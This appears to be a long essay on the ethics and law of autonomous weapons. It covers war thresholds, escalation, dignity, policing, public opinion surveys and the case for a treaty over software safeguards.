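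The philosopher Heather Roff has argued that even a state defending itself should not plan to use autonomous weapons, partly because wars become more likely as they become easier to fight. Phillips replies that the law requires states to treat force as a last resort, however easy it becomes to use. He also expects the states most able to build these weapons to be large, stable democracies, where extensive oversight would limit abuses.

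This reply shows only that a law-abiding government would not start more wars. Critics worry about governments that are tempted to stretch or break the law, and not all the countries developing these weapons are democracies. Oversight also depends partly on public attention. If Sharkey is right that people pay less attention when no soldiers die, robots would weaken the safeguard that Phillips relies on.

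### Halving the deaths and killing more people

A lower threshold could cancel out the benefit that Arkin promises. In this invented example, robots kill half as many civilians per operation as soldiers do:

| | Operations | Civilian deaths per operation | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Robots, same number of operations | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Robots, twice as many operations | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
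| Robots, two and a half times as many | 25 | 50 | 1,250 |

Arkin's thesis is true in all three rows with robots, because they always do better than soldiers in the same situation. But if the government doubles the number of operations, the robots save no civilians overall, and if it more than doubles them, more civilians die than before. The break-even point depends on how much the robots reduce deaths per operation. If they cut those deaths by 90%, the government would have to launch ten times as many operations to cancel out the benefit.

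The table leaves out people the extra operations might save. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, point out that a lower threshold could also make governments more willing to stop atrocities. In April 1994, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers at the start of the genocide. Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the United Nations force to a few hundred people while the killing continued. Governments that could have sent robots instead of soldiers would have had one less reason to withdraw.

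Human Rights Watch also warns that robots would shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. But civilians can make up a larger share of the deaths even when fewer of them die. Suppose an operation with soldiers kills 20 of the attacker's troops and 100 civilians, while the same operation with robots kills no troops and 50 civilians. The civilian share of these deaths rises from 83% to 100%, but half as many civilians die. Civilians would be worse off only if governments launched many more operations, took less care, or provoked an enemy into attacking civilians instead of soldiers.

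Governments can already put nearly all the risk of a war on other people without using robots. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, it lost nobody in combat, while its bombs killed about 500 civilians. Most of its aircraft had pilots, who often flew high enough to avoid enemy fire.

### What the American public will support

Researchers have mostly tested the idea that voters object less to a war when their own troops are safe. For the 2015 report, Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans online and randomly gave each of them one of 12 versions of a news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The versions differed in whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and in whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, protect oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a foreign government from its internal enemies. The drone stories said that no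 American military personnel would be at risk.

Drones got more support than ground troops for all four purposes, and more than piloted aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But the differences were small, about as large as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones would be decisive only if the public was closely divided. They note in their book that more than 70% of Americans favoured the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the government did not need drones to win support for it.

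For the book, they asked people to choose between pairs of attack plans and collected 10,000 responses. Respondents again preferred drones to ground troops, but their preference for drones over piloted aircraft was too small to be statistically significant. Whether a plane had a crew apparently mattered little to them compared with whether Americans would fight on the ground.

A high risk of civilian deaths reduced support for attacks more than using ground troops did. This is awkward for Arkin's defenders, because a governor that protected civilians better might also increase support for attacks.

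Later experiments cast doubt on even the small effect of drones. People who read that the military has chosen drones may infer other things about the mission, such as how dangerous it would be for troops on the ground. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three experiments in which the weather appeared to have determined the choice between drones and ground troops. This time, people supported both kinds of attack equally. People may have preferred drones earlier largely because of the kind of mission they associate with them.

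But the politicians who order attacks may be more afraid of casualties than voters are. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites research suggesting that American presidents and national security officials are also more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. A leader who overestimates the public's fear of casualties could start more wars once robots are available, even if the public would have tolerated some deaths.

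### Hundreds of strikes

The American drone campaigns show what one government did when it could attack without risking pilots. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under Barack Obama. It estimated that the strikes under Obama killed between 384 and 807 civilians, or roughly one per strike. As in the invented example, each attack killed relatively few civilians, but there were many more attacks.

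The numbers do not show how much of the increase drones caused. Without them, the United States might have left most of these targets alone, or it might have sent bombers or special forces, perhaps killing more civilians. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at Sudan and Afghanistan but did not keep up the attacks. This suggests that it would have done less without drones. But the attacks of September 2001 made Americans much more willing to use force, so the 1998 response is only weak evidence for this.

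The campaigns met little political resistance. Walsh and Schulzke write that Bush loosened the rules in 2008 to allow strikes on people who merely behaved like militants, such as armed men travelling in a convoy. Obama had promised to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, but he greatly expanded the drone strikes. Congress offered little criticism or public oversight under either president, even when the opposing party controlled it.

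Low risk also weakened a legal check on war in 2011, when the United States joined the air campaign in Libya. A 1973 law, the War Powers Resolution, gives a president 60 days to get Congress's approval for hostilities. The Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. This argument depended more on the troops' safety than on the use of robots, since piloted aircraft flew many of the missions.

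### When a machine is shot down

Putting machines at risk instead of people may also stop small clashes from growing into wars. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls the milder response to losing a machine "remote-controlled restraint".

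He tested the idea with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone. The other three had lost a similar plane and its crew of four. Everything else in the scenario was the same:

| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed plane (3 teams) |
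|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost drones joked about the incident, and one participant suggested sending Katunia a bill, whereas an Army colonel announced "The gloves are off" after the loss of a crew. The teams that lost drones still proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for future flights, because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

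Seven teams is a very small sample, but only the three that lost a crewed plane recommended strikes. If those three would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those teams is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted plane, even when the pilot had been rescued.

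A real case in June 2019 followed the same pattern. Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. Donald Trump said that nobody had been in the drone and that this made "a big, big difference".

This restraint has limits. Heavy drone losses might eventually provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they thought the rival wouldn't retaliate. His participants were American military personnel, and elected leaders might respond more to public anger.

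Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make governments readier to use force. He expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on his book of the same name. The effect on the number of wars therefore depends on how many confrontations occur and how likely each is to become a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crewed aircraft lead to 10 confrontations, each with a 20% chance of becoming a war. That gives two wars on average. If drones lead to 25 confrontations, each with a 5% chance, the average falls to 1.25. At those odds, drones would lead to more wars only if they more than quadrupled the number of confrontations. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to know which effect is larger.

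### Fights too fast to stop

People can show restraint after a shootdown only if they have time to decide how to respond. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour, but two autonomous systems could exchange fire many times before anyone understood what was happening.

Suppose two rival navies send autonomous ships to patrol the same strait, and each has programmed its ships to answer every shot with two. A faulty sensor causes one ship to fire by mistake. The other side fires two shots, and the first side answers with four. If each reply takes a second, the tenth reply comes ten seconds after the mistake and consists of 1,024 shots. If both sides answer each shot with only one, the exchange continues but does not grow, and if some of those shots go unanswered, it dies out.

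A perfect ethical governor on every ship might permit all of this. Once two states are fighting, an enemy warship is normally a lawful target, and the laws of war have no general rule against escalating a battle at sea. The law on starting wars limits force in self-defence, but the governor doesn't apply that law.

Stock markets have already had this kind of accident. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down about 1,000 points within minutes, before prices recovered. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but no one has the authority to halt the weapons of two rival navies.

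The Cuban missile crisis shows how valuable a delay can be. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorisation from Moscow, killing its pilot. John F. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States should destroy any missile site that shot down a U-2. Kennedy decided to wait, and reached a settlement with the Soviet Union the next day. If an autonomous weapon's rules of engagement had required the agreed response, the weapon could have attacked the site before Kennedy heard about the plane.

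Phillips thinks this kind of delegation conflicts with the requirement of legitimate authority. The decision to enter a war belongs to a state or another political community. If a weapon starts the fighting with no person involved, it is unclear whether a legitimate authority has made that decision.

An army could reduce the danger by forbidding its weapons to return fire until a person confirms that hostilities have begun. But this would slow their response, and Anderson and Waxman identify the increasing tempo of combat as one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. If each side expects the faster system to win, neither will want to wait for a person. Defences that only shoot down incoming missiles are a partial exception, because they can react within seconds without killing anyone on the other side, which gives leaders more time to decide what to do.

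### Would the same argument condemn body armour?

Defenders of military robots can reply that the threshold argument would also count against every other protection for soldiers. Body armour, field hospitals and armoured trucks all reduce casualties and so make war politically easier, but nobody wants to ban them. It also seems wrong to treat soldiers as hostages by keeping them in danger so that their deaths will restrain politicians. Anderson and Waxman count taking people off the battlefield as a potential benefit of autonomous weapons.

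One answer is that robots could reduce the risk to soldiers far more than body armour does. A government that sends 10,000 soldiers in body armour still expects some of them to die, but a government that sends 10,000 robots may not expect to lose anyone. Human Rights Watch takes roughly this position, calling lower military casualties a laudable goal but saying that removing people from combat entirely "could be a step too far".

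The surveys only weakly support this answer. Drones were barely more popular than piloted aircraft, which put a few people in slight danger. If the complete absence of risk had a special effect on public opinion, the gap should have been much larger. Keeping troops off the ground, which greatly reduces the risk, seems to matter more than eliminating the risk that remains.

A stronger answer is that robots also add fighting power. Armour protects the soldiers a country already has, but a country with enough factories could build more robots than it has people willing to enlist. It could then fight in several places at once without conscription, so fewer families would have to think about whether the wars were worthwhile.

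The complaint about hostages is a convincing reply to anyone who would keep soldiers in danger only to discourage war. But a critic can support protecting soldiers and still want something to replace the restraint that their deaths provided. Governments could require a vote in parliament before any attack abroad, raise a special tax for each war, or publish estimates of civilian deaths. These measures would apply equally to drones, piloted bombers and autonomous weapons.

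Protection can make war less likely. Israel's Iron Dome system shoots down rockets fired at its towns, and in the system's early years the US Defense Department reported a success rate above 80%. When rockets kill fewer Israelis, their government faces less pressure to invade in response. But it may also feel less urgency to end the conflict, so the long-term effect is uncertain.

### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

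Most of this evidence concerns drones flown by pilots on the ground, often thousands of miles away. Making these drones autonomous would not make the pilots any safer. Walsh and Schulzke therefore expect that greater autonomy would not further affect support for war by reducing fear of casualties.

The effect could be much larger on land, where armies still need soldiers to search buildings and hold territory. If Arkin's robots could do this work, a government could carry out a ground operation with little more political risk than an air strike. In the surveys, support differed most clearly between ground troops and aircraft, but the experiments in which the weather determined the choice suggest that even this difference may be small.

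Autonomy also makes larger campaigns possible. Remotely piloted aircraft need many trained people, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. Sharkey describes American plans for a single soldier to launch a large-scale robot attack from the ground and the air. With such robots, a government short of pilots would have one less reason to limit its operations.

However, Arkin's own survey suggests that many people dislike autonomous weapons, which could make using them politically risky. But these attitudes may change with circumstances. *AI on the Battlefield?*, which surveyed 2,500 Americans, reports that people who perceived more competition from other countries were more likely to support autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national experiment, warns that earlier studies relied heavily on American respondents and often described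 terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

The wargame results probably apply better to autonomous weapons, because a destroyed robot leaves no grieving family, whether or not it had a remote pilot. But Lin-Greenberg's drones were unarmed and had caused no harm. If an autonomous weapon had killed Katunian soldiers by mistake before it was destroyed, Katunia would have had its own deaths to avenge.

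The American campaigns are also a poor guide to wars between equals, because the militants could do little to stop the drones. In Ukraine, both sides use enormous numbers of drones, and both have still lost many soldiers. A government that expects a similar war has much less reason to think that robots would keep its people safe, so they might hardly lower its threshold for going to war.

Remotely piloted weapons, such as drones, keep soldiers out of danger as autonomous weapons do, but Human Rights Watch's proposed ban would leave them legal. The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war therefore supports this ban only if autonomy makes war easier in some further way, such as by replacing infantry or allowing more attacks than human pilots could manage. The danger of escalation at machine speed is a more direct reason to restrict autonomy, because a remote pilot who must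 approve every shot slows the exchange down.

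## Would killing by machine be wrong even if it obeyed the laws of war?

Some critics would want to ban a military robot even if it recognised every civilian, obeyed the laws of war in every attack, had a commander who answered for whatever it did, and made no government more willing to fight. They think a machine should not decide to kill anyone, including enemy soldiers whom a human could lawfully shoot.

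Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who succeeded Alston as the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, raised this objection in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council. He thought robots might comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, but he called the moral question an "overriding consideration". He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify using them. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and answers no to the second, unless people keep meaningful control.

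### A considered human decision

Asaro bases his objection on the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids "arbitrary" killing. Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary if no person made an informed and considered decision about that life, however well the machine chose its target. The person must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result, so a signature alone is not enough. By this standard, the 20-second checks of the names Lavender produced would not count as such a decision.

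Heyns adds that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds, so they have no such authority to hand over to a machine. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty for a certain crime. Human rights bodies object to such penalties because the legislature decides on the deaths in advance, without knowing the facts of any case. Someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, for situations they can only imagine.

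The comparison with sentencing is weaker in war than it first appears. A judge sentences a prisoner who is no longer dangerous and can plead for mercy. Soldiers, as Heyns himself explains, may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, without asking whether a particular one deserves to die. A general who orders an attack on every enemy tank in a valley also decides in advance that people will die.

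Asaro and Heyns also face a legal difficulty. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that in battle, the laws of war determine which killings count as arbitrary. On that reading, a robot that obeyed those laws would not kill arbitrarily, so Asaro and Heyns need a broader meaning of "arbitrary". They have some support from the treaty's negotiators, who understood the word to cover unjust killings as well as unlawful ones. But they would still have to show that killing by machine is unjust.

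Asaro and Heyns also differ on how close the human decision must be to the killing. Asaro wants a human decision for every use of force. Heyns wants a person to deliberate somewhere in the process, though not necessarily before each shot. If a commander studied a column of tanks and sent a robot to destroy it within the hour, Heyns might be satisfied, but Asaro would not.

Heyns also has a more practical reason for wanting people to bear the burden of killing. He argues that after the two world wars, leaders who had personally taken the main military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent a third. He fears that people who delegate killing will not learn such lessons from war. This is a prediction about behaviour, like the worry that robots would make war easier. But leaders who send robots would still have to decide whether to go to war.

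### Respect for the enemy

The argument from dignity is about how a person is killed. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would offend dignity because they cannot understand the value of a life, they have no compassion, and their software reduces people to data points. Heyns worries that one person's death becomes indistinguishable from the deaths of everyone else who happened to be within range.

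Sparrow tries to explain why any of this should matter in war, when soldiers may lawfully burn their enemies or blow them to pieces. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that even hostile acts must treat the other side as people. A soldier who holds fire because someone is a civilian, or fires because someone is a combatant, has recognised something about that person that matters morally. Sparrow argues that when a robot launches the attack, this relationship between two people is missing, and in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live.

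He then concedes that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot is the one that kills. If it is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and that officer could have the right kind of relationship with the victims. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and people who lay mines cannot know whom they will kill. Not knowing the victims does not seem to rule out respect for the enemy.

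Arkin's governor looks much more like a tool than a killer. Sparrow answers that advocates cannot easily praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions on its own and then call it a mere instrument. But his argument about responsibility and the strong version of the argument from respect both need a machine with real agency. If the robot lacks it, both arguments lose most of their force, so the second gives little independent support to a ban.

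Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet armies treat it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, but the duty to respect the dead is much more stable. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that this shared feeling makes the act disrespectful.

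This version of the objection does not require the robot to be an agent, but it depends on what people happen to think. If the public got used to armed robots, the same attack would express less contempt, and perhaps eventually none. Sparrow accepts this, and points out that people once thought chemical weapons were legitimate too. He thinks the present feeling is strong enough to justify a ban.

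### Artillery and mines

An artillery crew that shells a map reference may know no more about the people there than a commander who sends a robot to the same place. Much of ordinary warfare already violates dignity if dignity requires somebody to think about each victim. If a general decision about the area is enough, a commander can make that decision when sending a robot.

Defenders of the argument can point out that a gunner decides to hit a particular place now, whereas the robot's commander approves only a description of a target, and the people who match it may not have arrived yet. Anti-personnel mines work in a similar way, and most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Heyns, following Asaro, counts machines' lack of morality among the reasons for that ban. But governments were mainly reacting to mines that kept killing civilians for years after wars ended. The treaty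 also leaves anti-tank mines legal, although they too kill people nobody has chosen.

Sparrow notes that these comparisons might make people more uneasy about missiles and mines rather than less uneasy about robots. This is a fair reply, since one affront to dignity does not excuse another. But it means that autonomous weapons would be the far end of a long trend toward anonymous killing, and critics would have to explain why they draw the line at these weapons.

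### Would the victims prefer the more accurate killer?

Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians in a town and robots would wrongly kill 10. Anyone who treats dignity as more important than anything else must send the soldiers and accept 20 more deaths. It seems natural to ask the townspeople which they would prefer.

Sparrow considers the historian Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that consent based on such a preference is worth little, because an army that offers people a choice between robots and badly trained soldiers is threatening them either way. He also thinks it is wrong to judge robots by whether they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier who unlawfully kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse this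 by saying that others kill three.

Sparrow is right that the townspeople have not agreed to the attack, but their preference can still be a reason to choose robots. A hostage who asks for looser ropes has not consented to the kidnapping, but the kidnapper should still loosen them. Sparrow's second reply is better against someone who wants to excuse the ten deaths than against someone who wants to prevent the other 20.

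Asaro's proposal to use such machines only as advisers would avoid the conflict between dignity and accuracy when a person has time to consider the advice. The choice between dignity and saving lives would remain when a fight moves too fast for a person or the enemy has cut the radio link.

A robot that is better at sparing civilians helps the townspeople but not enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. Those soldiers also lose whatever chance there was that a human would show them mercy. The argument from dignity is therefore most distinctive as a defence of enemy soldiers, which may be why it attracts less public attention than the danger to civilians.

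### Does dignity add anything?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that dignity is a good argument against them. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but warns campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. People use the word for an inherent worth that nobody can lose, for social rank, and for the self-respect that humiliation destroys. She also concludes that autonomous weapons are not the only weapons or technologies that offend dignity.

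The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks that writers have stretched the word "dignity" until it covers all of morality. He would limit it to a few basic individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. He looks for violations among civilians because, in his view, soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. He finds one in the intense dread that unpredictable machines overhead could cause. But remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, so this does not count against autonomy in particular. He also sets soldiers aside too quickly, because conscripts often cannot opt out.

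We can see what dignity adds by considering a case where the other objections don't apply. A robot kills a soldier instantly in a lawful attack. It identified him correctly, a commander accepts responsibility, and a human pilot would have fired the same missile at the same moment. His family might still feel that it was worse for a machine to have selected him. They might say that a pilot might have spared him, but that is a claim about mercy, which researchers could in principle test. If their objection is that nobody thought about him at all, the same is often true of artillery. The remaining objection is about the meaning of the act, which Sparrow's appeal to convention probably explains best.

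The remaining objection is real, but it may not outweigh a large number of lives by itself. It is much stronger where the law already requires someone to consider each person individually, as in policing.

### Why a battlefield governor could not police a street

Human rights law applies in peace and war, but away from the battlefield its rules on killing are much stricter than the laws of war. In *Shaking the Foundations*, Human Rights Watch draws on two UN standards for police, from 1979 and 1990. Under these standards, police may use lethal force only if it is necessary to protect life, a last resort, and proportionate to the threat. Proportionality here limits the force an officer may use against the dangerous person, while in war it limits the harm to civilians nearby.

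| | Soldier in battle | Police officer | Arkin's governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a lawful target? | An enemy fighter, even one who is asleep or retreating | A person who poses a grave threat to life | A target of the right type in a kill zone, if the orders require an attack |
| Must other means come first? | Generally not | Yes, such as persuasion, a warning or less dangerous weapons | No, though it holds fire if the target surrenders |
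| How much harm is lawful? | Civilian harm that is not excessive for the military advantage | The minimum needed to stop the threat | Whatever the necessity table permits |

If a governor perfectly applied its battlefield rules on a city street, its killings would be murder. It could bomb a gang's convoy because the convoy was in the right place and somebody had ordered the attack, without checking whether anyone in it was about to hurt another person.

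Engineers could write stricter constraints, such as a ban on firing unless a person faces an imminent threat of death and every alternative has failed. The hard part would be deciding whether those conditions were met, as with the exception for cultural landmarks. But a robot has no life to defend, so one of the most common justifications for police shootings would not apply to it. For example, it could keep talking to a frightened man with a knife even if he stabbed it.

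Human Rights Watch argued in 2014, and again in 2025, that machines were unlikely to become intelligent enough to "talk down" a dangerous person. Language models can now hold long and persuasive conversations, so the claim about intelligence is out of date. A better objection is that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, and their fear could make them look threatening.

In 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot, controlled by a person, to kill a gunman with an explosive charge after he had killed five officers. Heyns warned in 2013 that armed drones had spread easily beyond recognised battlefields and that autonomous weapons could do the same, for example if governments treated the whole world as a battlefield against terrorists.

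### Protesters, bias and personal data

In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch adds three concerns to its earlier case. The first is the right to peaceful assembly. Demonstrators may push, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons without being violent, and a few violent people do not make everyone around them a lawful target. Police may never use firearms merely to disperse a crowd. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who interpret the 1966 treaty, said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force at an assembly without meaningful human intervention.

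Better software might recognise a mock weapon, but it would not remove what Human Rights Watch calls the "chilling effect". Fear of armed robots could keep people at home even if the robots never fired. Governments already frighten protesters with human police, but police officers sometimes refuse orders, and protesters often count on this.

The second concern is discrimination. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. All three were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time, and the other two more than 34%. Human Rights Watch also describes an AI model that predicted a wheelchair user travelling backwards would move forwards. More training data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. Software trained on military records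 might likewise learn to treat young men as fighters.

These dangers are serious, but they are not inherent to killing by machine. The error rates come from older systems, and human soldiers and police are biased too. Engineers can also measure a program's errors for each group more easily than an army can measure its soldiers' prejudices. Human Rights Watch calls many of its concerns "intrinsic and immutable", which fits the argument from dignity better than it fits error rates.

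Reducing bias can also worsen the third concern, privacy. A developer who wants fewer mistakes about people in wheelchairs needs more data about them, and may have to watch them more closely to get it. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that anyone's personal data could help to train a lethal algorithm, usually without that person's knowledge. This objection is strong against weapons that recognise people but very weak against a Harpy, which needs data about radars. It also applies to Lavender, which is not an autonomous weapon, so a rule about data might protect privacy better than a ban on autonomy.

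### Humanity and the public conscience

Critics use the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, to turn moral unease into a legal argument. No treaty specifically addresses autonomous weapons, so they argue that the clause applies and that killing by machine violates both parts of it. In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns links the principle of humanity to a human decision and warns that taking humans out of the loop "also risks taking humanity out of the loop".

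Schmitt replies that the clause only fills gaps. If the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern every attack by an autonomous weapon, there may be no gap for it to fill. Critics could answer that those rules govern an attack's effects but not who must decide on it, which leaves a gap. A 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice partly supports each side. The Court described the clause as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not find that the clause, or any other rule, prohibited nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

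"Humanity" is also a vague standard. In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta examines this complaint through ubuntu, an African idea of humanity, and points to the equivalent notion's influence on human rights law, the laws of war and criminal law. Vagueness alone is a poor reason to ignore a legal principle, since the laws of war already use vague terms such as "excessive".

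Some opponents think the search for an existing rule is a mistake. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing, concedes that nobody can derive a ban from just war theory or the laws of war. It argues that because the threat is new, people should declare new principles, including a human right not to die by a machine's decision. This is more candid than stretching the word "arbitrary", but states would have to agree to the principle before it could bind them.

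### What people tell pollsters

Opinion surveys matter here because lawyers cite them as evidence of the public conscience, and because Sparrow's appeal to convention depends on what people feel.

Lilia Moshkina and Arkin carried out one of the first such surveys, which Arkin reported to the Army. They asked roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and members of the public about three ways of killing in war. Respondents found killing by a human soldier the most acceptable, killing by a robot under a soldier's control less so, and killing by an autonomous robot the least acceptable. The political scientist Charli Carpenter later surveyed Americans, and the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group in Canada, put a questionnaire online in 14 languages. The polling company Ipsos has since surveyed people in many countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

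| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshkina and Arkin, 2007 | About 430 people online | Whether an autonomous robot may take human life in war | 56% said no |
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | The trend towards fully autonomous weapons in war | 55% opposed, 26% in favour |
| Open Roboethics, 2015 | About 1,000 people in 54 countries | An international ban | 67% in favour |
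| Ipsos, late 2018 | About 18,800 adults in 26 countries | The use of autonomous weapons in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| Ipsos, late 2020 | About 19,000 adults in 28 countries | The same question | 62% opposed, 21% in favour |

The results are consistent even though the samples were very different. In the Open Roboethics survey, 60% of respondents also said they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones. This is some evidence of what victims would prefer, although the question gave respondents no reason to think the autonomous weapons would be more accurate.

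There are good reasons to be cautious about these survey results. Open Roboethics let people choose whether to take part, which probably attracted those with strong views. Ipsos used online panels, which in poorer countries overrepresent urban, educated people. The Ipsos question explained that the weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and that the United Nations was reviewing their legal and moral implications. It did not mention civilian casualties or what an enemy might do. Opinion also varied by country, and Indians were the most favourable to the weapons.

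In experiments in 2016 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when told this would protect American troops. So a majority can oppose the weapons in general and still accept them in the situations where a government would most want to use them. A defender of the Martens argument could reply that public conscience means people's considered principles, not what they will tolerate when afraid. But the quick answers in the Ipsos polls are not considered principles either, so this reply would also count against using those polls as evidence of public conscience.

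When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons in 2018, 66% chose the statement that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% chose lack of accountability. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested such reasons more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans. They found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more mistakes than systems with a human operator, but found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. If these results hold elsewhere, much of the public's moral objection may weaken as the machines become more accurate, and Sparrow's convention would weaken with it.

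## Why do the objectors want a treaty and not better engineering?

More accurate robots might win over much of the public, but not critics who distrust the robots' owners. An army with a flawless ethical governor could still switch it off, and other countries would struggle to find out. So these critics want states to bind one another by treaty. Their opponents reply that a treaty would be just as easy to evade and might outlaw weapons that save lives.

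### A safeguard its owner can remove

Every rule in Arkin's governor has an "active" field. If someone changes the entry for cultural landmarks from yes to no, the robot may attack targets beside a church. An army could also lower the certainty threshold, τ, or change the necessity table to permit more collateral damage, and the robot's log would still record that every attack complied with its rules. The two-key lock would not prevent these changes if the government wanted them, because the government holds both keys.

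The temptation is strongest when a war is going badly, because a governor works by letting some targets go. Suppose two rival states both own governed robots, and one of them scores its possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented, and higher is better):

| | Rival keeps its governor | Rival removes its governor |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps its governor | 3 | 1 |
| This state removes its governor | 4 | 2 |

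Whatever the rival does, this state gains a point by removing its governor. If both states reason this way, each ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both kept their governors. Neither has to want civilians dead, since each may remove its governor only because it expects the other to do the same.

However, the same table could describe two states that had promised to keep a person in control of every attack, because waiting for a person also means missing some targets. States would still be tempted to cheat under a ban, which can only deter them through penalties. If a rival has a chance *d* of detecting the cheating and can impose a penalty of *P* points, cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* × *P* is more than 1. With a penalty of 5 points, a chance of detection above 20% would be enough, so inspectors would not have to catch every cheat. But the objectors still need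 to show that other states could detect a broken ban more easily than a missing governor.

One clear advantage of treaties over software is that leaving them is slow and public. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. A state that withdraws remains bound for a year, or until the fighting ends if it is at war when the year is up. An army can change τ in its software in seconds, without anyone outside the army knowing.

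Even so, governments sometimes leave treaties when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the 1997 landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they wanted mines to deter Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way, though the departing countries' neighbours would have some warning.

### Checking software and checking attacks

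A robot with a governor looks the same as one without, so inspectors would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and states are reluctant to show their software to anyone. At the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Even if an army did show inspectors its code, it could install a different version after they left.

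Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban has much the same problem. Weapons become autonomous in small steps, as software takes over flying, then tracking, then suggesting targets. The last step, from suggesting a target to attacking it, may require only a software update. A remotely piloted drone that complies with a ban could therefore already contain almost everything needed to violate it.

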